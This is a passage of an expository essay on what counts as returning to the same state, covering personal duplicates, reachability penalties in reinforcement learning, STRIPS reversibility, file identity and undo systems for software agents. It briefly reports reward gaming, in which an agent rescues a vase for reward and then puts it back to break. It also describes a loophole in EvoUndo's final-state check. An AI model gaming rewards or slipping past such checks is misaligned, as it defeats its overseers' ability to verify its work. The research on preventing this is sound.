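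Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued in 2016 that it is a fallacy to prefer gradual replacement to scanning and copying, and Labukt cites them for a similar criticism of the idea that speed matters. A patient who agrees with them can choose whichever method is cheaper. But gradual replacement requires a living brain, so it cannot help the woman who died on 1 April. She has only the copy, so she can hope to survive only if a copy is enough for survival.

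If the woman at home is alive, it would be wrong to correct the clinic's mistake by killing either woman. Even someone who counts only total happiness would object, since the woman killed would lose decades of life. Parfit could say that the woman at home has less to lose than most people who face death, because someone will carry on nearly everything she cared about on 1 March. But she has lived through March and wants to go on living, and so does the copy, who has just woken up. Both will want the house and think of the same man as their husband. He has spent March with the woman at home, though the copy has done nothing wrong.

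## How planning and reinforcement learning define a return to the same state

A programmer who wants a robot to leave a house as it found it has to give the robot a rule for what counts as the same state. Researchers in two branches of computer science, automated planning and reinforcement learning, have worked out such rules in detail. In automated planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one state to another. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions work best.

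### Markov decision processes

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards the agent gets. For a household robot, one state might be "vase on the stand, robot in the kitchen", and the action "go to the hallway" might succeed 99% of the time. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

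"Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, however the agent got there. A description of Ashby's pendulum that leaves out its velocity fails this condition.

Beyond that, the modeller can choose what to include in a state. A description that leaves out which vase is which predicts everything else as well as one that includes it, since exact duplicates behave alike. It becomes inadequate only if the reward depends on which vase is which, for example because the owner pays the robot's operator a bonus for keeping vase A safe.

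### Reachability and its penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, looked for a way to train agents that avoid needless damage. A robot carrying a box across a room should walk round a vase, even if nobody thought to mention vases in its instructions. One approach is to penalise the agent according to how hard it would be to get back to some baseline state, such as the one it started in. If *x* is the current state and *y* is the baseline, the reachability of *y* from *x* is

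*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over policies of E[γᴺ].

Here *N* is the number of steps the policy takes to get from *x* to *y*, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Krakovna and colleagues call *R* "coverage". If γ is 0.9 and the agent can reach *y* in three steps with certainty, *R* is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it can never reach *y*, *N* is infinite and *R* is 0. As γ approaches 1, *R* approaches the highest probability of ever reaching *y*, regardless of how long it takes.

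The designer multiplies the penalty, 1 − *R*, by a weight and subtracts the result from the agent's reward. With a suitable weight, the agent takes the short detour around the vase but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

A program can calculate *R* recursively, because the reachability of *y* from one state depends on its reachability from the next:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = γ × max over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*) *R*(*x*′; *y*).

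The calculation starts from the rule that *R* is 1 when the agent is already in *y*. The program therefore needs a state equality test to recognise *y*, and every other value of *R* depends on that test.

### A broken vase under four descriptions

On Monday, A is on the stand and B is in the cupboard. On Tuesday, A breaks, somebody puts B on the stand, and the rubbish collectors take the shards away for good. With Monday's state as the baseline and no discounting, the penalty on Wednesday depends on what the state records:

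| What the state records | Monday | Wednesday | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which vase is where | A on the stand, B in the cupboard | B on the stand, cupboard empty | 1 |
| How many vases are in each place | One on the stand, one in the cupboard | One on the stand, none in the cupboard | 1, or 0 if the agent can buy another |
| Whether a vase is on the stand | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Everything that has happened | History up to Monday | History up to Wednesday | 1 |

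If the state description lists each vase by name, no action can restore Monday's state. The agent could buy a third vase that matched A in every detail, but that would add vase C to the description without bringing back A.

If the state records only the number of vases in each place, the agent has used up the spare, but any matching vase from a shop would restore the count. The penalty is therefore 0 if the agent is sure to find one, and 0.2 if the shop has only an 80% chance of getting another.

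If the state records only whether a vase is on the stand, Wednesday's state is the same as Monday's. The penalty would also be 0 if somebody had replaced A with an orange vase, because the state doesn't include colour.

If the state contains the full history, the agent can never return to an earlier state. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) notes that "no history ever repeats". The penalty would therefore be 1 even if nothing had broken, which is the same difficulty the owner faced when she argued from history. A designer could instead set the baseline to the history that would have happened if the robot had done nothing. A robot that did nothing would then get no penalty, but straightening a picture would get the same penalty as burning the house down.

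### Two unbroken vases change places

Now suppose both vases are intact but the robot has swapped their positions. Swapping them back would take two steps, and γ is 0.9. If the state records which vase is which, *R* is 0.9² = 0.81 and the penalty is 0.19. If it doesn't, the robot is already in the baseline state, so *N* is 0, *R* is 1 and the penalty is 0.

The penalty of 0.19 measures how long the swap would take to undo, not how much the swap matters. In a bigger house where undoing it took ten steps, the penalty would be about 0.65. Without discounting, it would be 0, because the robot can certainly swap the vases back.

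A programmer can name the vases without being a haecceitist, because "A" can be short for "the vase that was on the stand when the robot arrived", and a camera can follow that vase along its path. A robot would also have to tell the vases apart this way, since they look identical.

Naming objects doesn't settle whether repairing one returns the robot to the same state. If gluing A makes "A is intact" true again, the robot can get back to Monday's state, but if the state also includes cracks, it can't. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Krakovna why a robot couldn't just mend the vase it had broken. She answered that if mending takes time, discounting still gives the robot a reason to go around the vase.

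### Counting the states an agent has lost

Since the penalty can't exceed 1, an agent that has made the baseline unreachable has nothing more to lose by breaking everything else in the house. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which adds up the losses over every state *s*:

*d*(*x*; *y*) = Σ max(*R*(*y*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*), 0).

In their example, an agent can break either of two vases, which gives four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. An agent that starts with both intact can reach all four. Once it has broken the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both intact or the one with only the second broken, so the penalty without discounting is 2. If it breaks the second vase too, the penalty rises to 3.

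They also calculate the penalty for an agent that has broken only the first vase when only the second is broken in the baseline. The penalty is 1 because the agent can't reach the state in which only the first vase is intact. If the vases are duplicates and we stop distinguishing between them, the four states become three: two vases intact, one or none. The agent's state now matches the baseline, so the penalty is 0. The penalty also falls from 2 to 1 for breaking one vase and from 3 to 2 for breaking both, although the damage is the same.

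Substitutes are a bigger problem for empowerment, a related measure of, roughly, an agent's ability to reliably bring about many different futures. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could replace a dish of sushi with a vase and have as much empowerment as before. Relative reachability counts only lost options, so new ones can't make up for them.

They tested several penalties in small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Both routes leave the agent on the far side of the box, so the agent and the box can't both get back to where they started. An agent with the simple penalty for making the starting state unreachable therefore had no reason to prefer the longer route and never learned to take it. An agent with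 the relative reachability penalty did learn to take it, over a wide range of penalty weights. The simple penalty might also have worked if the state had recorded only the position of the box. It would then have distinguished the two routes, because the agent can push the box back after the longer route but not after the quickest one.

Designers also have to decide which baseline to use. If it is the starting state, an agent may take sushi away from someone about to eat it, because the sushi was uneaten at the start. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the agent has no reason to interfere with the meal, but other problems can arise. In one experiment, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and its penalty was the distance between the current state and the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. It took the vase off the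 belt, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt to break.

### States that are similar enough

Requiring an exact match may be unreasonable in a house, where dust and air keep moving. Krakovna and colleagues also define a version of reachability that gives credit for getting close. Each state scores e^(−δ), where δ is its distance from the baseline. The baseline scores 1, and a state infinitely far away scores 0. Without discounting, reachability is the highest long-run average score the agent can achieve. Exact matching is the special case in which every state other than the baseline is infinitely far away.

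Suppose the best state the agent can reach has everything in place except that B is on the stand instead of A, and that this state is at distance *w* from the baseline. The penalty is then 1 − e^(−*w*). It is 0 if *w* is 0, one half if *w* is ln 2 (about 0.69), and 1 if *w* is infinite.

With discounting, the agent collects part of its score at each step on the way back. In the case of the two exchanged vases, if the house counts as equally wrong until the swap back is complete, the penalty is

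(1 − γ²)(1 − e^(−*w*)).

With γ at 0.9, this gives a penalty of 0.19 if *w* is infinite and 0 if *w* is 0, as before. If *w* is ln 2, it is 0.095.

Whoever chooses *w* decides how far a duplicate makes up for the original. A hotel manager could set it at 0, while an owner whose grandmother carried vase A across a border would set it much higher. Measuring the vases won't help to find the right value, because a distance based on shape, colour and weight is always 0 for exact duplicates. *w* can be greater than 0 only if the description includes names or facts about the past.

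Krakovna said in the interview that a designer can also ask whether the agent can reach any state in a *set*. If the set contains every state with an intact blue vase on the stand, B qualifies. This is more flexible than leaving the names out of the description, because the robot can still keep track of which vase is which for other purposes.

### Named and unnamed objects in planning

In STRIPS, a style of planning that dates from 1971, a state is a set of facts, such as "A is on the stand" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action reversible if other actions can undo its effects and return to the original state. In symbols, if *a*[*s*] is the result of doing *a* in state *s*, there has to be a sequence of actions π such that

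π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*.

A return to the same state requires exactly the same facts to be true as before. Partial restoration does not count, so a mended vase with one recorded crack fails the test, just as a heap of shards does.

An action is *uniformly* reversible if one sequence of actions undoes it from every state under consideration. One small domain in the paper has a single fact and two actions, one that removes the fact when it is true and one that adds it in any state. If the fact is "the door is open", the first action closes an open door and the second makes sure the door is open. The second action always undoes the first, but no single sequence always undoes the second, because the door ends up open whether it was open or closed before.

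Planners usually give every object a name. According to *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning* (2023), they do this even when telling the objects apart is not important, and with many objects the number of possible states can become enormous. The standard illustration is the Gripper domain, in which a robot moves balls between rooms. *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models* (2024) describes the balls as interchangeable because they are identical. A planner can therefore put them in a "bag" and track only how many are in each room.

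Dong, Shi and colleagues automated this step in *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025). In one of their examples, a robot has to swap four white balls in one room with four black balls in another. If each ball has its own name, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to distribute them between the rooms. If the program tracks only the number of balls of each color in each room, there are 5 × 5 = 25. A plan that works with these counts also works for other numbers of balls.

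The method puts objects in the same bag only if the same facts hold of them and the goal requires the same of them. If the goal said that one particular white ball had to end up in the owner's study, the description would list that ball separately, even if it looked just like the others. A planner can therefore avoid swapping a keepsake for a duplicate, provided the goal mentions the keepsake.

Names also affect how the robot can undo a mistake. If it has carried ball 1 to the wrong room, a planner that uses names has to send ball 1 back, while one that only counts balls can send back any ball from the same bag. Faber and colleagues mention that planners can sometimes shorten a plan by removing an action along with the later actions that reverse it. Without names, a planner could also remove an exchange of two identical balls, because the exchange leaves the state unchanged. This is fine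 for balls but would be a serious mistake for babies in a maternity ward, where it matters which baby is which.

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, ask how much it costs to undo an action whose outcome is uncertain. In their running example, a shopping agent has an item in its cart and places an order. If the order has not shipped, the agent can cancel it, search for an item and put it in the cart, at a cost of 1 each. If the order has shipped, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling, which costs 10 and brings the total to 12. Their definition requires the agent to return to exactly the original state. But that state is described only as "in cart", so any item that meets the user's requirements will do, even if it is a different kettle from the one the agent returned.

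Undoing a shipped order takes a budget of twelve if everything goes well. Canonaco and colleagues call this a weak budget, because it guarantees only that some route back stays within it. A strong budget covers the worst case. The shopping example has no strong budget, because items can sell out before the agent adds them to the cart, and it must then search again, possibly many times. The researchers suggest that an agent should get human approval before taking actions without an acceptable strong budget. They tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems and found weak budgets for 900, of which 383 also had finite strong budgets. They proved that another 158 were irreversible and could not classify the remaining 813.

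A low budget is useful to a shopper who would accept any suitable kettle. But a low budget would be misleading if the agent had sold a kettle that had belonged to the user's late father, because buying a different kettle would still count as reversing the sale.

### Agents that learn from what they see

The definitions so far assume that the agent, or its designer, knows where each action leads. In *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), the agent estimates reversibility from experience. Each time it acts, it stores the state it was in and sets a deadline *K* steps later. The action scores 1 if a later state matches the stored one before the deadline, and 0 otherwise. The running average of these scores is the action's estimated reversibility in that state, and actions with low estimates reduce the agent's reward.

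This measures how often the agent actually returns, whereas Krakovna and colleagues measure how well it could return if it tried. An agent that never swaps two named vases back will learn to treat the swap as irreversible, though undoing it takes only two steps.

Sorstkins and colleagues also describe an earlier method by Grinsztajn, which uses the order in which states occur to estimate whether a change is reversible. If one state nearly always comes after another, the change from the earlier to the later is probably irreversible. If each comes first about half the time, the change is probably reversible. Consider a household that often breaks vases and immediately replaces them from a large stock. If the states don't distinguish one vase from another, "vase intact" comes after "vase broken" about as often as before it, so breaking a vase looks reversible. If the states identify each vase,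 "A broken" always comes after "A intact", so breaking vase A looks irreversible.

The 2025 method can also undo a step by rolling the agent back to its previous state if the result of an action looks much worse than expected. In CliffWalking, a grid game in which the agent has to avoid stepping off a cliff, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8%. A state in this game is little more than the agent's position, so the program can restore it by assigning an old value to a variable. Physical damage, such as a smashed vase, can't be undone this way, and even in software a rollback restores only what the program includes in the state.

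Many agents know only what they can observe. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) discusses agents that treat two histories as the same state if their latest observations match. When such an agent enters the hallway on Wednesday and sees a blue vase on the stand, it is back in Monday's state, just as a visitor would think. This is true even if the agent itself knocked A over, because its state doesn't include its memories. At the other extreme, an agent that treats every history as unique would never be in the same state twice, so it could learn very little from experience. The paper calls this kind of agent "more of a theoretical artifact than a realizable algorithm".

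Most useful agents are somewhere in between. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies rules for grouping histories into states. If the groups are too broad, the agent may be unable to represent the best policy, and if they are too narrow, it learns slowly. *Exact Reduction* suggests grouping histories by the future reward the agent can expect from each action. An agent that works for a hotel could then put "nothing happened" and "A broke and B replaced it" in the same group, because its future rewards would be the same in both cases. An agent rewarded for looking after the grandmother's vase would have to keep the two histories apart. It could not do this just by looking at the vase, so it would need to remember the accident.

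### Armstrong's bucket of water

If the right description depends on what people care about, a measure of reversibility may need information about their preferences. Stuart Armstrong argued for this in *Reversible changes* (2019) with a thought experiment. A robot's fastest route goes through a shallow pool, and taking it would mean kicking a bucket of water into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's.

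If people care only about roughly how much water is in the bucket, the robot can undo the damage by refilling the bucket from the pool. If they care about the exact balance of salts, because they prepared the water for an industrial process, undoing the damage would take a lot of work. If they care about the particular molecules, nobody can undo it. Armstrong's example is the water from the last bath that someone's adored husband took before he died.

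Armstrong argued against having the robot avoid the bucket in every case, because almost any action does irreparable harm by *some* standard, and a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. Sometimes the robot should kick the bucket, and only human preferences determine when.

Alex Turner objected to Armstrong's framing of the problem. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. He said its purpose is to keep the agent from taking so much power that people can no longer get it to do what they want. It isn't meant to infer what matters to people from the state of the world, and literal reversibility hardly matters to how it works. For agents with limited perception, it uses goals defined over what they sense, so nobody has to think about molecules. Armstrong answered that if the designer chooses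 the goals at random, some may involve the salts or the molecules and others may not, so the robot could protect a worthless bucket or kick a precious one.

Michael Cohen, another commenter, defended Turner's method. He argued that for most goals it makes no difference which atoms are in the bucket, so a refill with the same salt content restores nearly everything. The penalty for kicking the bucket would roughly match the difficulty of recreating the mixture. The robot would take more care with a mixture that is hard to recreate than with an easy one, without knowing anything about human preferences. This works well for the industrial water, but it fails for the bath water because hardly any goals involve those particular molecules. The average loss is therefore tiny, even though the widow has lost everything she valued about the water.

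Donald Hobson suggested comparing the large-scale effects of the robot's actions. If slightly different water would make a nuclear reactor explode, the difference is significant, even if the water looks the same now. Armstrong replied that people's standards of similarity don't follow physical ones. Someone who just needs a liquid will accept purple-tinted alcohol in the bucket, while for the widow any change is irreversible. Her grief is a real effect, but she will grieve only if she finds out, so a robot that refilled the bucket while nobody was looking could pass Hobson's test.

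Krakovna's main point was that a measure with no information about preferences gives the same penalty whether or not the water has sentimental value. She thought the discussion of molecules was a distraction. But she also thought a measure could use such information. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire, its designer can reduce the weight of the penalty. The designer can also give extra weight to states that people care about, and the robot may be able to infer some preferences from the state in which it finds things. Armstrong agreed, and added that low-impact agents need to know only some human preferences, since people with very different values can agree about what counts as low impact. In the later interview, Krakovna said that a useful measure with no information about preferences is probably impossible.

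A robot can sometimes infer people's preferences about keepsakes from the surroundings. If a plain vase stands alone in a locked cabinet, somebody probably values it. But if the grandmother's vase stands on an open shelf with five duplicates, the robot has to ask.

### Keepsakes and replaced persons

Suppose a robot smashes a keepsake and puts an exact duplicate in its place. In another house, a robot kills a woman and builds an exact duplicate of her, memories included. Leaving discounting aside, the definitions give these results:

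| How the agent compares states | The keepsake | The woman |
|---|---|---|
| By named objects | Not restored | Not restored, if the duplicate gets a new name |
| By counts of similar objects | Restored, if the robot made the duplicate or replaced the spare it used | Restored |
| By the latest observation | Restored | Restored |
| By full history | Never restored | Never restored |
| By similarity | Penalty of 1 − e^(−*w*) | Penalty of 1 − e^(−*w*) |
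| By expected future reward | Restored, unless the reward depends on the original | Restored, unless the reward depends on the original |

The keepsake is the easier case because the owner can say what she wants. In the interview, Krakovna explained that side effects matter because people may have other uses for their surroundings later. If a robot breaks a vase, nobody can put flowers in it for a dinner party. A duplicate would serve that purpose equally well. But if the owner wants to show her children the vase that crossed the border, only the original, A, will do. A's irreplaceable value affects the robot's behaviour only if the designer gives A a name or includes a task that requires it.

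The names of objects don't capture everything that matters. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner asks readers to test the suggestion that impact is closely related to changes in the identities of objects. His counterexamples include losing your keys and having your heart broken. If you lose your keys, they are still the same keys, but you are locked out.

A planner can't determine whether a woman's duplicate is her, because the programmer has to answer that question before the planner starts. In Parfit's teletransporter case, for example, one programmer could represent a trip to Mars as an action that deletes the fact "Mary is on Earth" and adds "Mary is on Mars". Another could represent it as an action that deletes "Mary is alive" and adds "Replica is alive". A return trip restores the original state in the first model but not in the second, although the machines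 do the same thing in both. If the scanner leaves the original unharmed, the first model ends up with Mary on Earth and on Mars at the same time. A STRIPS program allows this unless someone has added a rule against being in two places at once.

Leaving names out of the state description gives a worse result, because the robot that kills the woman incurs no penalty once the duplicate is finished. Similarly, a farmer who kills a hen and replaces it leaves total happiness unchanged. Discounting would add a penalty only while the duplicate was being built. Including the woman's full history in the state would rule out a return to the earlier state, but if the penalty were measured against the starting state, the robot would get the same penalty for making her a cup of tea as for killing her.

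A better solution is to record only one fact about the past, whether the robot has killed anyone. A duplicate can't reset this record, just as B couldn't reset the count of A's breakages. If the designer gives this fact enough weight, the robot has a strong reason not to kill, whether Parfit or the animalists are right about the duplicate. The designer still has to decide what counts as killing, including whether a robot that operates a teletransporter kills someone by pressing the button.

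## Deleted files, backups and undo functions for software agents

Many people now let software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, edit and delete their files. An agent's mistakes ought to be easier to fix than a broken vase, since a computer can copy a file exactly. But "I got the file back" can mean several things, and an undo function may be good enough for one of them but not another.

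### Four ways of being the same file

Suppose the student from the first section saves her thesis chapter as `chapter3.txt` in a folder called `thesis`. The folder and file name together are the file's path, which is how people usually pick out a file. A path can stay the same while everything stored there changes, as when a program overwrites a file called `latest.log` every night.

On systems such as Linux and macOS, each file has an inode, the file system's record of that file. The inode holds the file's size, owner, permissions, timestamps and the location of its data on the disk, but not its name. A folder is a list that pairs names with inode numbers, so one file can have two names, and moving it to another folder on the same disk doesn't change its inode number. Having the same inode is the closest thing a file has to numerical identity, but a matching inode number alone doesn't prove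 that a file is the same one, because the system can give a deleted file's number to a new file.

The third criterion is contents. By this criterion, all empty files are the same file. Programs often compare contents using a hash, a short number calculated from all of a file's data. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, two files with different contents are extremely unlikely to have the same hash by accident.

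The last criterion is origin, meaning who or what produced the data and through which chain of copies they reached this disk. The four come apart in ordinary use:

| What happens | Path | Inode | Contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student renames the chapter | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| She copies it to a USB stick | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| She corrects a comma and saves | Same | Often different | Different | Same, apart from the comma |
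| A stranger happens to type the same text | Different | Different | Same | Different |

The third row surprises people. Many text editors save a file by writing a new one and giving it the old one's name. A student who has saved a file forty times may have used forty different inodes without ever thinking she had lost a file.

### One chapter, deleted and restored

A backup program copies a student's chapter at 2:00 on Tuesday morning. The student rewrites the introduction between 9:00 and 10:30, deletes the file by mistake at 11:00, and restores it from the backup at 11:40.

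Deleting the file removes its name from the folder. The system frees the inode and the disk space only when the file has no names left and no program has it open. If the student had given the chapter a second name in a folder called `to-print`, the original would still be there at 11:00, and restoring the backup would leave her with two separate files instead of one file with two names. Corrections she then made in the `thesis` folder would no longer appear in `to-print`, and she might not find out until she had printed the wrong version.

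In the simpler case, where the chapter had only one name, this is what she gets:

| Feature | After the restoration |
|---|---|
| Path | The same |
| Contents | As they were at 2:00 |
| Inode | New |
| Permissions and modification date | As before, if the backup program recorded them and puts them back |
| Time of the last change to the inode | 11:40, because the system sets this itself |
| Shortcuts that store the path | They work again |
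| Web links to a file in cloud storage | They may stay broken, if the service tied them to the deleted file's own number |
| The new introduction | Gone, unless an editor window still has it |

How much work a restore loses depends mainly on the backup schedule. Railway, a cloud hosting company, offers daily, weekly and monthly schedules, according to its help page *Backups*. If an accident is equally likely at any moment, restoring from a daily backup loses 12 hours of changes on average, and restoring from a monthly one loses about 15 days. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which uses a running log of changes to rebuild a database as it was at a chosen moment.

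Restoring a backup can also destroy data. When a customer restores a database backup, Railway puts a new storage volume at the old volume's path and keeps the old volume, disconnected, but removes every backup newer than the one the customer chose.

A backup program can't undo what people and other programs did while a file was missing. Suppose a script on the student's computer assembles the thesis every hour and emails it to her supervisor. At 11:10 it sent the thesis without the third chapter, and by 11:40 the supervisor had written back to ask about it. After the file is restored, the student still has to answer that email.

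### Whether any copy will do

The philosopher Katalin Farkas claims that digital objects are not irreplaceable. This is plausible because the copy can do everything the deleted file did, and the student doesn't miss her old inode. Similarly, on Goodman's view, any correctly spelled copy of a novel is genuine.

The claim that an exact copy can replace a lost file doesn't imply that a copy can always be found. If the only known recording of a dead friend's voice were deleted, there might be no other copy, but an exact one found on an old phone would do just as well. Apparent exceptions often involve something besides the file. Someone may treasure the floppy disk on which her mother saved recipes, but then she values the physical disk as well as the files on it.

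A harder case is a saved game that two brothers played together for years before one of them died. The surviving brother would probably be content with a copy from a backup, but he might not be content with an identical file that a stranger had produced by happening to make all the same moves. He cares about the file's origin, and a backup preserves that because its data was copied from the brothers' own game. So Farkas's claim is very plausible for copies and less so for coincidental duplicates.

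The Canadian computer scientist Matthew Skala discussed this sort of origin in his 2004 essay *What Colour are your bits?* He used "colour" for facts about where bits came from, which nobody can discover by examining the bits. Suppose a licence allows a customer to keep a backup of a program. She can restore the program from that backup, but if she downloads it from a pirate site instead, she may be breaking the law, even though the two files have the same hash. Lawyers care a great deal about colour, but it seems like nonsense to many programmers because a computer has only the bits to work with. The customer could label her copy with its source, but the label is just more bits, which anyone can copy or forge.

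Secrecy also can't be determined from a file's bits. If a thief copies the private key that protects a company's servers and then deletes the original, the company can restore the key perfectly from a backup, but it would be foolish to keep using it. The key has lost its value because someone else has a copy, much as Xanthippe became a widow when Socrates died, without anything happening to her.

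### Making up for an action

Database researchers had to deal with such side effects decades ago. A transaction that ran for hours could lock the records it was using, and everyone else had to wait. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction *T* has a compensating transaction *C*, which undoes its effect in the sense that matters to the business but need not return the database to its exact earlier state. If the saga has to stop after step *j*, the system compensates for the finished steps in the opposite order:

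*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

Suppose a travel program books a flight and a hotel and then finds that no hire cars are available. It cancels the hotel, then the flight. The airline now has a free seat again, along with a record of a cancelled booking. The airline may also have turned away another passenger while the seat was taken, and that passenger may since have bought a train ticket.

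Agents that book flights and send emails have the same problem. Borrowing from this work on databases, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

| Class | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action leaves the outside world unchanged | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Setting and unsetting a flag |
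| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action can make the result acceptable | Sending a correction after an email, cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | A settled payment, unique data deleted without a backup |

"Idempotent" is a misleading name for the first and safest class. In computing, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once, and the paper gives this as the formal definition. Deleting a file meets this definition, so it would belong in the safest class. The paper's verbal definition, that the action leaves the world unchanged, is better because it excludes deletion.

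The classes matter most when a user changes her mind halfway through a task. Suppose an agent has compared venues, booked one for Thursday and designed an invitation, and the user then asks for Friday instead. The agent looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, which is the booking. It goes back to just before the booking, cancels it and continues, keeping its comparison of venues. In 1,008 test runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this worked about as well as restarting the whole task and discarded less than a tenth as much finished work.

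Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better planner cannot avoid the consequences of an action the agent has already taken, so the remedy is better tools, such as a booking service that allows cancellation. That seems right, but they tested simulated tools with preassigned classes, so the tests don't show whether the classes fit real files and emails.

### Is recreating a deleted file an exact inverse?

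Zhai and colleagues list creating and deleting a file among their examples of reversible actions, with a two-way arrow between them. The reversal works for most purposes in one direction. If an agent creates a file where there was none and then deletes it, the folder has the same contents as before, though its modification date has changed.

It is much more doubtful that creating a file can undo a deletion. The file `chapter3.txt` might hold a thesis chapter, a shopping list or only spaces, and deleting it gives the same result in each case, much as the action in the planning example left the door open whether or not it had been open before. An agent that creates a new `chapter3.txt` has an empty file. To undo the deletion, it also needs a record of what the old file contained.

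So the class of a deletion depends on more than the action itself. If the agent has no copy of a unique file, deleting it is irreversible, as the paper says. If the agent has an up-to-date copy and the description of the state includes only paths and contents, the deletion is reversible. If the description also includes inodes and every timestamp, the deletion is compensable, because recreating the file gives an acceptable result but not an exact one. The deletion is also compensable if the supervisor has already received a thesis without a third chapter.

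Under the strictest description of a computer's state, hardly anything an agent does would be reversible, since even reading a file can update its last access time. As in reinforcement learning, someone has to choose a test for when two states count as equal before "reversible" has a definite meaning.

### EvoUndo's test

Some agents can now change their own harness, which is the prompts, tools, settings and other software around the language model. Such a change may help with one task but cause problems later, when someone will want to remove it. In *EvoUndo*, published in August 2026, Sah, Jain and colleagues ask whether agents can write a reliable undo procedure for each change.

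Their design starts from the problem with deleted files. Before making a change *m* to a state *s*, the agent saves a "witness" *w*(*s*), a record of whatever the undo procedure will need. The change itself may also produce a receipt *r*, for example the number of a network connection that didn't exist before. The undo procedure *u* then has to produce a recovered state

*ŝ* = *u*(*m*(*s*), *w*(*s*), *r*)

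that counts as the same as *s*. Suppose the agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The new state contains only the 60, so the witness has to record the 30. It also has to record that there *was* a limit, because if there had been none, the right way to undo the change would be to delete the setting.

To decide whether the restored state *ŝ* is the same as the original state *s*, the system uses a list of the things the change affects and a comparison rule for each type. Files count as the same if their contents have the same SHA-256 hash, even if their inodes and timestamps differ. Settings may come back in any order, but filters that handle requests one after another must come back in their original order. Everything else the system tracks must match exactly. An undo procedure can therefore pass if it replaces a deleted file with an exact duplicate, but it fails if it leaves a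 temporary file somewhere else.

To prevent the agent from cheating by leaving effects off the list, the system independently compares the states before and after the change and rejects any list that omits an effect it has observed. In a test with 300 deliberately incomplete lists, it caught all 300. The comparison covers only the final state, though, so an undo procedure that made an unexpected change and reversed it before the check would still pass.

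An undo procedure also has to work from more than one starting point. A procedure that always sets the time limit to 30 seconds looks perfect if the original limit was 30. The researchers tested each procedure on ten states whose results the agent could learn from and on forty hidden states, half of which differed from the others in structure.

The language model gpt-oss-120b received 600 tasks that called for a change to the harness. In 122 cases the change wasn't useful. In 281 it was useful and the undo procedure passed the recovery test. The remaining 197 changes, about two in five of the useful ones, failed the test.

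Whether those 197 changes could be undone depended heavily on the language available for writing undo procedures. The basic language has commands for restoring settings, prompts, tools and routing rules. An extended one adds ordered lists of filters, event listeners, files and network connections, and lets a procedure undo several kinds of change in a set order. Sah and colleagues wrote a program, with no language model in it, that builds an undo procedure by working backwards through the change. The program could undo 48 of the 197 changes in the basic language and 191 in the extended one. It failed on the other six because of its own shortcuts, and nobody has shown that they are impossible to undo.

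For 143 of these changes, "this cannot be undone" would have been true in one language and false in the other, although the changes were the same. The language model's results followed this pattern. With only a rough indication of what had gone wrong and up to four attempts, it repaired none of the 197 in the basic language and 180 in the extended one. More detailed feedback helped in the basic language but lowered the score in the extended one from 180 to 167. A second model did not show that drop.

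An obvious alternative is to save the entire state before each change and restore all of it to undo the change. The researchers tested this on 300 new tasks in which somebody makes a second, legitimate change before anyone undoes the first. Restoring the full snapshot failed all 300 times because it brought back the old state exactly, which erased the second change as well. A simpler method saves and restores only the parts that the first change touched. When the two changes affected different parts of the harness, this method succeeded every time, while EvoUndo's procedures succeeded in 243 cases. When both changes affected the same part, the simpler method succeeded in 159 cases and EvoUndo's procedures in 131.

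The simpler method therefore did better in this comparison, as the researchers acknowledge. They designed EvoUndo for changes that a program cannot reverse just by restoring saved values, but they haven't shown that it handles those changes better. EvoUndo also does not track anything outside the harness, such as other companies' services, so it cannot undo a sent email.

### Going back without forgetting

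An agent's state includes its context, the record of instructions, actions and results that the language model reads before choosing what to do next. If an undo function restored everything, including the context, the agent would have no record of its failed attempt and would probably make the same choice again.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this. It records a checkpoint of the agent's working folder and context each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system restores the files and context from that checkpoint, then adds the note to the context. The resulting state never existed before, because it combines the old files with knowledge of how the last attempt went.

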